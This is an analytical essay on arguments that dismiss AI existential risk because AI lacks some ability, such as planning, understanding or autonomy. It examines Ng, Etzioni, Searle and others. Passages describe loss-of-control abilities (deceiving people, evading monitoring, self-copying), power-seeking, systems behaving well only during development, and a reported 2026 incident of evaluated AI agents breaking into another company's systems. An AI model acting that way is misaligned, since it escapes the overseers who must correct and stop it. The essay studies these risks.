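# Dismissing AI risk because of what AI cannot do

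## What these arguments claim and what they need to be true

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all raised this concern in the field's first decades, and prominent AI researchers have taken it up again in recent years. Many other people think the danger is small. One of their most common reasons is that AI lacks some ability it would need to be dangerous, such as the ability to plan, reason, understand, or act without being told to.

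A limit claim is a statement that AI, or one kind of AI, cannot do a certain thing, either ever or for a long time. A capability-limit dismissal concludes from a limit claim that AI poses little danger. People can accept the claim without drawing that conclusion. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could not originate anything and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. She was not discussing danger. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes her remark in a catalogue of reasons for not worrying about AI. Using the remark this way requires a further premise, that a machine with this limit poses little danger, and people who make the argument often leave that premise out.

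### The argument in standard form

With the missing step put back, the argument runs:

1. The danger requires ability C.
2. AI lacks C.
3. AI will go on lacking C for as long as matters.
4. So the danger is small.

Line 1 is the linking premise, that the danger requires ability C. Line 2 is a claim about the present, and line 3 is a forecast. The argument is valid, because if the danger requires C and C never arrives, the danger never arrives either. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to dispute at least one premise, and any of the three could be false even if the other two are true.

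- **The linking premise fails** when harm can happen without C. Some people say that AI has no body and so cannot hurt anyone, to which Yampolskiy replies that a system with internet access could hire people, spend digital money or order synthetic DNA.
- **The present fact fails** when AI already has C. Against the view that machines cannot plan, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, points to AlphaGo, a program that out-planned the best human players at the board game Go.
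- **The forecast fails** when C arrives early. Bengio admits that before ChatGPT he and most other AI researchers expected abilities at its level to be decades away.

A vague C can hide a flaw in the argument, because a meaning of C that makes it true that AI lacks C may make it doubtful that a dangerous system needs C. An example is "AI has no true intelligence". If true intelligence means thinking the way humans think, Bengio agrees that AI lacks it, but he sees no reason why a dangerous system would need it. If it means solving hard problems, a dangerous system plausibly does need it, but then the critic has to show that AI cannot solve them. If the critic uses the first meaning in one premise and the second in the other, both premises can be true without supporting the conclusion.

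How long "for as long as matters" is depends partly on how long it takes to prepare. Bengio notes that laws, regulators and treaties take years to set up, sometimes decades. If C is fifteen years off and an effective treaty would take twenty, the forecast "not for fifteen years" would be correct, but it would not be reassuring because the treaty would come too late.

### Never, not with this method, not yet

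"AI cannot do C" has at least three meanings, and they support different conclusions.

The strongest claim is "never." Combined with a sound linking premise, it would settle the matter permanently, so it needs an argument from principle, not just a list of things that today's systems get wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini relay the standard reply from the philosopher David Chalmers that evolution produced human-level intelligence, so nothing in principle stops people from producing it too. That reply does not show that anyone will succeed, or when.

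"Not with this method" is a claim about one way of building AI. Most claims about the limits of large language models (neural networks trained to predict text and then usually trained further to follow instructions) are of this kind. If such a claim is true, researchers know not to rely on that method for the missing ability, and one family of systems may be harmless in one respect. The claim does not cover other methods, or the same method with something added. For example, Bengio suggests combining the knowledge and fluency of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, with AlphaGo's planning.

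"Not yet" supports the weakest conclusion of the three, that existing systems are safe as far as C goes. Everything else depends on the forecast. "Not yet" is also the only one that a failed test can establish directly, but people routinely cite failed tests as though they showed "never". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey with the same title as Yampolskiy's, compare this to listing the faults of a dumbwaiter to prove that nobody will ever build a high-speed lift. The comparison is fair up to a point, but many machines with faults never turned into anything better.

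### Misuse and loss of control

Whether a danger requires C depends on the danger. The two that come up most often are misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people do with the help of AI, such as making weapons or breaking into computers. Loss of control is when AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can correct them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) stress in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that the two rest on different assumptions about what AI can do.

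Misuse requires little of an AI system. A person supplies the goal, the plan and the persistence, and the system only has to add some knowledge or skill that the person lacks. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers took an AI system for designing medicines and used it to search for poisons instead. It produced thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known agent. The system needed no goals of its own to do this. The relevant limit for misuse would be a lack of useful expertise, which developers have found hard to demonstrate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts of evidence published before December 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.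 The experts say it is hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds such people back.

Loss of control requires much more. The same review lists three conditions: a system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the chance. The relevant abilities include carrying out long plans despite obstacles, deceiving and persuading people, detecting when it is being tested, evading monitoring, and making working copies of itself. The experts do not agree on which combination would be enough.

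| Ability | Does misuse need it? | Does loss of control need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | No | No |
| A body | No | Not to escape control; perhaps to manage without people afterwards |
| Goals of its own | No, the user has them | Usually, though a person could give a system a harmful goal |
| Long-range planning | Not much, the user can plan | Yes |
| Evading oversight | No | Yes |
| Expert skill, as in biology or hacking | Yes, beyond what the user has | Partly: hacking could help a system resist shutdown |

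A proof that AI could never form its own goals would greatly reduce the concern about losing control of AI, but it would barely reduce the concern about people misusing it.

Whether AI has the abilities needed for "loss of control" depends partly on how the term is defined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and judged that the systems of 2025 were not capable enough to cause it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, uses a looser definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), where the term means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. That paper, published in September 2026, examines an incident from that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems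 of the AI company Hugging Face. (An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a browser or a code editor, towards a goal.) The panel found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had all come together, although people did stop the agents. The incident does not refute the earlier report's judgement, which rests on the stricter definition, but it makes it much harder to claim that AI lacks the abilities without specifying what it lacks them for.

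### Where planning and autonomy enter the case for danger

Bales and colleagues set out the best-known argument for catastrophe through loss of control, which they call the Problem of Power-Seeking. They leave misuse aside and ask four questions.

AI systems would have reason to seek power because money, resources and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, an idea philosophers call the Instrumental Convergence Thesis. Even a system whose only aim is to prove theorems could use money to hire assistants or pay for computing. AI systems might succeed in getting power because they might be far more capable than people at gaining it. This could end in catastrophe because the systems might compete with humanity for the same resources and might disempower people to stop them from interfering. Such systems might be built anyway because some developers will not believe in the danger,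 competition will hurry others, and a system might behave well during development and badly after release.

The thesis depends on planning and autonomy because it applies only to systems that have goals and choose actions to reach them. A program that sorts photographs, for example, has no use for money. Bales and colleagues say the assumption that advanced AI will have such goals may need more scrutiny than it has had. In support of the assumption, they cite the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who argues that goal-directed systems are so useful for complex work that designers will build them on purpose, or training will produce them by accident. They also cite Eric Drexler, who argues that people can and should build advanced AI without goals of this kind.

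Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that having goals is a matter of degree. She imagines a house-tidying machine made of a vast number of reflexes ("if the body is in the hallway, move north"). It tidies reliably, but it never looks for new ways to tidy and has no urge to become better at wanting things. Buyers might prefer such machines, since a machine that pursues its goal by every available means is hard to live with. Drexler's and Grace's points are both about what developers need not build. They are not limit claims, so both could hold however capable AI becomes.

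Bales and colleagues describe three ways AI systems might get power, and only the first requires superhuman capability. Software is easy to copy, so a very large population of merely competent systems might also gain power through their numbers if they cooperated. Or people might hand power over because the systems do useful work, as when an army lets AI run its drones. Showing that AI will never be cleverer than people would therefore rule out only the first of these. In Bengio's view, AI need only match the best human AI researchers, because a company could then run hundreds of thousands of copies and speed up everything else. Bales and colleagues also say outright that the argument does not assume that AI is conscious.

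### Dismissals that rest on something else

Some well-known arguments against worrying have no missing ability in them, or seem not to. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three from the popular press.

The Distraction Argument is that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms AI is doing now, such as bias and misinformation. Such talk is said to feed hype, let technology executives dominate policy, and make companies and legislators focus on the future. Swoboda and colleagues grant that some trade-offs exist but find little evidence for the main effect. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rush of investment than talk of existential risk, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. One could add that the argument, even if sound, is about where attention should go and doesn't show how large the danger is.

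According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings, such as those of careless designers, credulous users and malicious politicians. We have good reason to work on these failings anyway, so the conclusion is that AI takeover scenarios need few resources of their own. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every bad decision counts as frailty, the premise is true of all technology and therefore uninformative. If only some failings matter, identifying them may require studying the takeover scenarios.

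According to the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, humanity will have chances to stop a superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, even if one is possible and has bad goals. People could decline to build it, keep control of its power supply, keep it away from weapons or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues think the chances that come after it is built are weak, since a superintelligence would foresee them, and that the chance not to build it depends on recognising the danger in time and on rival companies cooperating. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, called for in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues' reply about the later chances depends largely on the definition of superintelligence, and people might well catch a system only somewhat better than they are. But the argument also depends on a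 claim about what AI cannot do, because being able to switch a system off is reassuring only if the system cannot prevent it.

Another objection in Bales and colleagues' survey relies on an ability AI would have, rather than one it lacks. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a machine with the kind of general intelligence that could threaten humanity could also reflect on its goals, and so might not keep a monstrous one.

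### How the catalogues file claims of impossibility

Yampolskiy sorts objections into six groups: priorities, technical, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The technical group includes claims that something is impossible, such as "Superintelligence is Impossible" and "AI Can't be Conscious". The priorities group includes claims that advanced AI is far off, such as "Too Far" and "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people in all areas). This is close to the division between claims of "never" and claims of "not yet" or "not with this method".

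But his replies attack different premises, and he doesn't point this out. He answers the point about consciousness by denying that an AI must be conscious to be dangerous, and the point about novel plans by citing systems that already make them. He gives a third kind of answer to people who think superintelligence is impossible, writing that most of them allow it some tiny probability, and that a tiny probability times the infinite value of the universe is still enormous. This argument is poor because it would work equally well for any imagined catastrophe. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy repeat it, but concede in a footnote that its resemblance to Pascal's wager is a weakness.

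Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort sceptical arguments by the mistake they think the sceptic is making. Their headings, which include "Crux of Time Illusion" and "'Something' Is Impossible Illusion", label the arguments as wrong before the reader reaches the evidence. They also invite doubters to prove that superintelligence could never arise. A sceptic needs to argue for that only if they say "never", not if they say "I see no sign of it".

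### Doubting AI's abilities and fearing it anyway

Many people who doubt AI's abilities do not dismiss its risks. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, blames many of the dangers on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". He fears what happens when people trust machines that do not deserve it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts a claim about what AI systems could not do in 2025, but still urges governments to prepare because it does not accept the forecast that this limit will last.

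A system can also be dangerous because it is unreliable. The same review describes invented legal precedents, faulty code, and a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Agents increase the risk because they act before anyone has checked their work, and several agents built on one model may all fail together. The linking premise is backwards for this kind of harm, because the missing ability is what causes it.

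*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure which kind of failure to expect from AI. The researchers gave models the same task repeatedly and split the error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. They call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence". A model with an incoherence of 0.8 gets 80% of its error from variance, so its failures look more like confusion than scheming. Whether larger models were more or less incoherent depended on the experiment, so the researchers doubt that scale alone will remove the problem. They expect occasional "industrial accidents" and less of the steady pursuit of a wrong goal that the power-seeking argument needs. Incoherence would make a takeover less likely but accidents more likely, and how bad an accident is would depend on what people had put the system in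 charge of.

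## Superintelligence as too distant to worry about: Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni

In early 2015, a journalist asked Andrew Ng about the fear, voiced by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, that AI might wipe out the human race. Ng was then chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company, and had earlier taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he replied that he didn't work on the problem of evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He was more worried about machines taking people's jobs. At a conference that March, he made the comparison in its best-known form: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says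 Robots Will Take Your Job*). In a written answer in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that nobody had even landed on the planet yet.

Ng thought human-level AI was far off because translation systems had by then processed more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. This "not with this method" claim was reasonable in 2015, but it doesn't support an estimate of "hundreds of years", because knowing that a new idea is needed is little help in predicting how long people will take to have it. The transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, appeared in 2017, two years after Ng's claim, though it is debatable whether it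 is the sort of new idea he had in mind.

Ng's word "evil" suggests that a dangerous AI would have to want to do harm. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had objected to this picture a couple of months earlier. The worry it described was that human extinction would be a side effect of what a capable system did, without the system having to wake up and want it. Ng also said he did not know how to work productively on so distant a problem. That is a claim about what researchers can usefully do rather than what AI can't do, and it could be true of a problem only twenty years away.

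### The 2016 survey

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, looked for data on how distant other researchers thought superintelligence was. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, whom it recognizes for significant contributions to the field, usually over ten years or more. The survey's only question quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows (41%) answered.

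| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline stating that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He reached that conclusion by adding the last two rows together. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* relays his conclusion that 92% of the fellows thought superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

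The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat, but Bostrom had. In Bostrom's survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, more than half of those who responded saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Bostrom's case also did not depend on an early arrival date, and he thought the experts in his own surveys put too little probability on late ones. Russell had taken part in Etzioni's survey and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted one of the best-known people worried about AI as evidence that experts were not worried.

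Part of the problem is that the option "More than 25 years" covers both 2042 and the year 3000. BioEdge quotes one fellow who wrote "Centuries most likely. But not never", and that answer belongs in the same row as Russell's. The row therefore includes both people who agree with Ng and people who think work should start at once, with no way to tell them apart.

Dafoe and Russell also overreach a little. They say Etzioni could just as well have run the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, but expecting something to happen is weaker than thinking it inevitable. They also cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The example is a good warning against confident forecasts by eminent people, but it was picked because the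 forecast failed, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail. The fellows were right on the one part of the survey that can be checked so far. None of them expected superintelligence within ten years, and it had not arrived by March 2026.

In a short response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still described his survey as data about the risk of AI, and did not address the objection that he had asked only about dates.

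### How much time would preparation need?

Dafoe and Russell mainly argue that a risk can be real even if it is distant. They compare AI risk to climate change, which nobody proposes to ignore just because the worst of it is more than 25 years away. They are right, but Ng could agree, because he did not deny that evil AI might one day be a real problem, only that it was worth working on yet. Whether the distance of the risk justifies waiting depends on how long the work takes.

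The World Economic Forum article predicted human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to, but still called for research to begin, on the grounds that a good outcome would probably take several decades of research and coordination. If that means thirty years, preparation for superintelligence in 2045 had to start in 2015. If superintelligence arrives in 2215, as on Ng's lowest figure, the work can wait until 2185, and Ng was right to do something else. The dividing line in Etzioni's survey was 25 years, which is shorter than the preparation, so a fellow could put superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and still have to conclude that the work was late. Etzioni's own dates were later. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of fifty or a hundred years and up, and fifty years would leave two decades to spare.

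The thirty-year figure is rough, because it rests on a comparison with managing climate change and nobody has prepared for superintelligence before. Some of the work may also be impossible to do early, since a researcher in 2015 could not study systems that did not exist. This supports Ng's position somewhat, but less so for slow political work, such as treaties, which depends less on the details of the technology.

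### Etzioni's canaries

In a 2020 essay, Etzioni named in advance the signs that ought to change people's minds, which few sceptics have done. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to warn of bad air. The essay, "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization", ran in *MIT Technology Review*. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* reprints it in full with a critic's comments.

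Etzioni ruled out two popular signs. He rejected winning at Go because he credited AlphaGo's victory to the people who had framed the problem and designed the solution. He thought passing the full Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell a machine from a person in conversation, would come too late, because a machine that passed would already be at human level. He chose four signs meant to fall between these two.

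**Substantive conversation.** Etzioni would count it as a canary if Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, could hold a substantive dialogue on a rich topic. He told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large and asked what he should do, but Alexa didn't know. Answering requires working out that "it" means the trophy, and Etzioni found it hard to believe that AI that couldn't do this was about to take over the world.

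Chatbots have held such conversations since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, if not before, so this warning sign has appeared. Progress was already visible when Etzioni wrote. A reader commenting on the *Response* noted that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had raised the best machine score on puzzles like the trophy one from 63% to 71%, against about 92% for people. Etzioni chose the conversation itself as evidence of understanding, so chatbots meet his test even if, as one could object, they produce the right words without understanding them.

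**Self-driving cars.** Driving requires life-critical decisions in real time, among unpredictable people, and AI can fail badly in unusual situations, such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the road. Etzioni supported putting limited self-driving cars on the road once they reduced accidents, but said the canary would die only when they reached "human-level driving". By 2025, driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities, which is probably limited deployment in Etzioni's terms. A car would clearly meet his standard if it could go wherever an ordinary licensed driver can, in the same weather and with no more accidents, but it is unclear whether a service confined to chosen areas does.

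**AI doctors.** AI could already read medical images with superhuman accuracy in 2020, but Etzioni considered that a small part of a doctor's job. A doctor also interviews patients, considers complications, consults colleagues and copes with cases nobody anticipated. A system would therefore have to handle ordinary patients from the first interview to the follow-up, with results as good as a doctor's and no doctor correcting it. High marks in a medical exam would not be enough. No system has been shown to do this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes harmful medical answers from AI, which are a reason to doubt that any system can, though answering questions is also only a small part of the job.

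Etzioni doesn't discuss how regulation could delay both of these signs. Regulators decide who may drive and who may practise medicine, so a country could keep AI doctors out of its clinics long after they were good enough. Anyone watching the clinics for a warning would not see one.

The first sign Etzioni listed was a machine that could formulate its own learning problems and prepare the data for them. A teenager who wants to be independent, for example, decides to learn to drive, signs up for lessons, notices that parallel parking is going badly and practises it. Machines, he wrote, did only "the last mile of learning", the statistical calculation, after people had chosen the problem and prepared the data.

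This sign is the hardest of the four to score because Etzioni set no threshold. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to make a model better at arithmetic, and the agent finds the model's weak spots, writes exercises for them, trains the model and checks the result. That is most of what the teenager does. But the wish to improve came from a person, and Etzioni's account of human learning begins with "a personal motivation". The agent fails the test if the motivation has to be the machine's own and passes otherwise, so whether this sign has appeared depends on which reading is used.

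One sign has appeared, one is arguable, one is unproven and one is undefined. By Etzioni's rule, a single sign is enough. He ended by quoting Ng's line about Mars and adding that "until the canaries start dying, he is entirely correct".

Etzioni could still say that conversation was a badly chosen canary, since a machine could talk well on rich topics while being far from human level in other ways. That may be true, but it would also count against the method, which depends on someone knowing beforehand which abilities come shortly before human-level AI.

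The critic's sharpest comment is about what happens after a canary collapses, when Etzioni promised there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide on red lines that AI must not cross. Yet he had introduced the canaries as signs that superintelligence was "around the corner", and he gave no figure for either phrase. A warning thirty years ahead would be useful but would hardly mean that superintelligence was around the corner, while a warning three years ahead might come too late to help anyone who had waited for it. The critic, writing as COVID-19 began to spread, compared waiting for a canary to collapse to funding the agencies that fight epidemics only after an epidemic has started.

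Etzioni also complained that people who plan for very unlikely catastrophes are repeating Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake outweighs any improbability. He is right about arguments like Yampolskiy's, but Dafoe and Russell did not argue that way. The critic replied that human-level AI arriving soon was more likely than a house fire, which people insure against without relying on Pascal's reasoning.

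### What they have said since 2023

In October 2020, Etzioni was still discussing his "canaries", the signs that general intelligence is approaching, in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020). In the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT was widely used, an interviewer at a policy conference suggested to him that generative AI hadn't changed his views at all. He could have brought up the canaries then, but didn't. According to the transcript, Technology Policy Institute's *AI* (2023), he replied that generative AI was "remarkably powerful and creates a new set of threats", but was still a tool with "very, very limited autonomy, if any". He also called spending time with the new chatbots "completely essential, and surprisingly entertaining".

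He had grown more worried about misuse. He talked about AI weapons and cyberattacks, asked who would be liable if a chatbot gave out instructions for a bioweapon, and noted that inspectors would find AI much harder to track than uranium enrichment. He was as doubtful as before that AI would take over, but no longer mainly because the prospect seemed far away. He had gone back to an older argument, recorded in *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (University of Washington, 2014), that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with autonomy, and that a machine will no more act for its own purposes than a calculator will start making its own calculations. No canary is directly relevant to that argument, except perhaps the one about learning problems. He also warned the audience not to extrapolate from the previous year's progress, because he did not believe the exponential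 would continue.

In October 2026 Etzioni debated the physicist Max Tegmark, who thinks AI poses a grave danger. Etzioni reports in *Etzioni on AI* (2026) that they disagreed over whether that summer's breakout by OpenAI's agents was a case of rogue AI or of human error. They agreed that companies cannot regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need. These views concern control and blame, and none of them depends on when superintelligence arrives. Limiting access is useful mainly if AI systems might do harm with access they don't need, so Etzioni now supports a precaution against harm that he considers unlikely to come from a machine's own will.

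Ng has changed his position less. He told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the odds of AI causing human extinction were about one in 10 million over a century, and that large companies were stoking fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he repeated the charge in September 2026, calling the warnings "much more science fiction than science". In Constantin's account, he bases this on the industry's desire for publicity and favourable regulation, not on any of Etzioni's signs. Companies may well have such motives, which is a reason to discount their testimony but has no bearing on how dangerous the technology is. Constantin responds that the European Union's AI Act lists loss of control among its systemic risks, but this is no better as evidence, since legislators can be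 wrong about a risk too.

Thinking that superintelligence is probably far off is not enough to justify putting the risk of extinction as low as one in 10 million. If there is a 1% chance that superintelligence arrives within the century, the chance that it then causes extinction can be at most one in 100,000. If the chance of arrival is 50%, the chance that it then causes extinction can be at most one in 5 million. Ng therefore has to be nearly certain either that superintelligence is more than a century away or that it would be harmless, and his remark about Mars supports only the first claim.

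## The claim that machines understand nothing: from Searle to "stochastic parrots"

Ng's argument works only if superintelligence is far off, but the philosopher John Searle made one that does not depend on timing. In October 2014 he reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that had set off the public debate about AI risk, for The New York Review of Books. He argued that computers only manipulate symbols, so they have no beliefs or desires of their own and therefore cannot be malicious.

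### Searle's argument

Searle relied on the Chinese room, a thought experiment he had first published in 1980. He imagines that he, knowing no Chinese, sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book. People outside hand in symbols, and he follows the rules to decide which symbols to hand back. In the version he wrote for Scientific American in 1990, the rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. If someone asked for his favourite colour, he would answer without knowing he had been asked a question. Searle thinks a computer is in the same position, because a program gives it only rules for handling symbols.

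Against Bostrom, the argument runs:

1. A computer running a program only manipulates symbols by rule.
2. Manipulating symbols by rule is not enough for understanding what they mean.
3. So a computer has no beliefs, desires or motives of its own.
4. A superintelligence could set out to destroy humanity only if it had a real motive.
5. So there is no real danger that one will.

Philosophers still argue about line 2. The usual objection is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system, including the rule book, might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do everything in his head, and still not understand any Chinese.

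Line 3 goes further than what Searle said he had shown. In an earlier exchange with the biologist John Maynard Smith in The New York Review of Books, he said his result was only that running a program does not guarantee a mind, and denied that it was "a computer can't be conscious". He accepted that an artefact could have a mind if it had causal powers equivalent to the brain's. The review's argument depends on the stronger claim that computers have no motives at all. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, quotes him making this claim when he says that such machines have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

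No test result could prove Searle wrong, because the man in the room gives perfect answers and understands nothing. Perfect answers from a computer would therefore be no evidence of understanding. ChatGPT appeared eight years after the review and did not refute it, and Searle's claim does not belong on a list of failed predictions. He claimed a limit on inner states, meaning what a system experiences, believes or wants. Events can refute a claimed limit on performance, meaning what a system can get done.

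Because of this protection, lines 1 to 3 set no limit on what computers can do. If a computer can answer like a native speaker without understanding Chinese, another computer could plan a cyberattack without understanding what an attack is. The case against danger therefore depends on line 4, the linking premise.

### A chess program that does not want to win

Searle's own example is a good test of that premise. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Searle says that it did not literally play chess, because a player has to be conscious of playing and Deep Blue was not conscious. Even if he is right, Kasparov still lost. MIRI imagines a person trapped on a giant board where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush people. That person would want to know how good Deep Blue was at winning, and would not be comforted to hear that it did not meet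 the definition of a chess player.

Searle anticipated the objection. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes him granting that behaviour is enough when a computer flies a plane or wins at chess. But Searle argued that if we fear a maliciously motivated superintelligence, the malice has to be real. Hibbard replied that the danger lies in the behaviour, whatever is behind it. He noted that Google worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe even though nobody had claimed they were malicious.

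Searle is right that a machine without motives cannot be malicious, but Bostrom had not said it would be. Bostrom's book calls its definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", or felt experience. A footnote adds that it seems irrelevant to the book's concerns whether a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something. MIRI points out that Searle mentions neither passage.

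Stuart Russell states the worry without referring to minds. He is concerned about the ability to make good decisions, where "good" means that the expected results score highly on an objective that people have written down. If the results depend on *n* variables and the objective mentions only *k* of them, a system that maximises the objective will often push the others to extreme values, because nothing in the objective stops it. For example, a factory controller whose only objective was to maximise output would heat the nearby river as far as the machinery allowed if that gained one more unit. Real systems may not maximise anything so single-mindedly, as Grace's house-tidying machine illustrates, but that is a point about their design, not about consciousness.

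Software has already done damage without wanting anything, though on a scale far short of a takeover. In 2012, faulty code in Knight Capital's trading algorithms made millions of trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million.

Searle's argument does not rule out misuse, and he finds it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human they recognise. MIRI concedes that AI might need humanlike consciousness to plan or to model other minds as well as people do. If so, a lack of consciousness would limit what AI can do, which could have helped Searle's case. But he cannot easily use this point, because the man in his Chinese room performs perfectly without understanding.

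In 2014, the roboticist Rodney Brooks expressed a similar view as a forecast. He thought that a malevolent AI would need to be sentient and have a will, and that it would take spectacular luck to get AI with "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years. We may not be able to tell in 2044 whether he was right, because nobody knows how to measure a lizard's intentionality.

### Turing on what machines will never do

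Turing had noticed in 1950 how easily people mix up the two sorts of limit. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he collected claims about what a machine would never do under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". His examples included learning from experience, using words properly, doing something really new, falling in love, and enjoying strawberries and cream. A test could show whether a machine learns from experience, but it is much harder to see what would show that it enjoys strawberries.

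Turing replied that people rarely support such claims. They have seen thousands of machines, each useful for only one narrow purpose, and they conclude that all machines must be like that. He thought many of these machines' limits came from their small memories. He compared the reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

Turing also suspected that many claims that a machine could never do X were the argument from consciousness in disguise. If someone describes a method by which a machine could do X, the critic is seldom impressed, because the method has to be mechanical and so seems "rather base". A critic who responds this way is objecting to the mechanism, however well the machine performs.

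Turing's reply weakens an inference from the machines of his day, but it gives no reason to think that a machine will do any particular thing. The same reply applies to people who extrapolate from AI's recent successes, since a few years of progress are also a small sample.

### A limit from mathematics

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith do offer support for a "never". Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons:

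1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it operate inside a computer.
3. So no computer can equal human intelligence.
4. A machine would have to equal it to rule the world.

In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith says that getting past these barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. Unlike Searle's claim, this one is about what machines can do, so a machine could disprove it by doing what Smith says machines can't.

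Line 3 follows from the first two lines only if a machine has to model the brain to match what a brain does. But aircraft fly without modelling birds, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without modelling him.

Landgrebe and Smith answer this in an earlier paper, *There Is No Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). A learning system finds regularities in a sample, and the sample is a good guide only if new cases resemble it. People in conversation keep changing the context, so no collection of past conversations is representative of future ones. They concluded that a machine could cope with dialogue in restricted settings but never master it in full generality.

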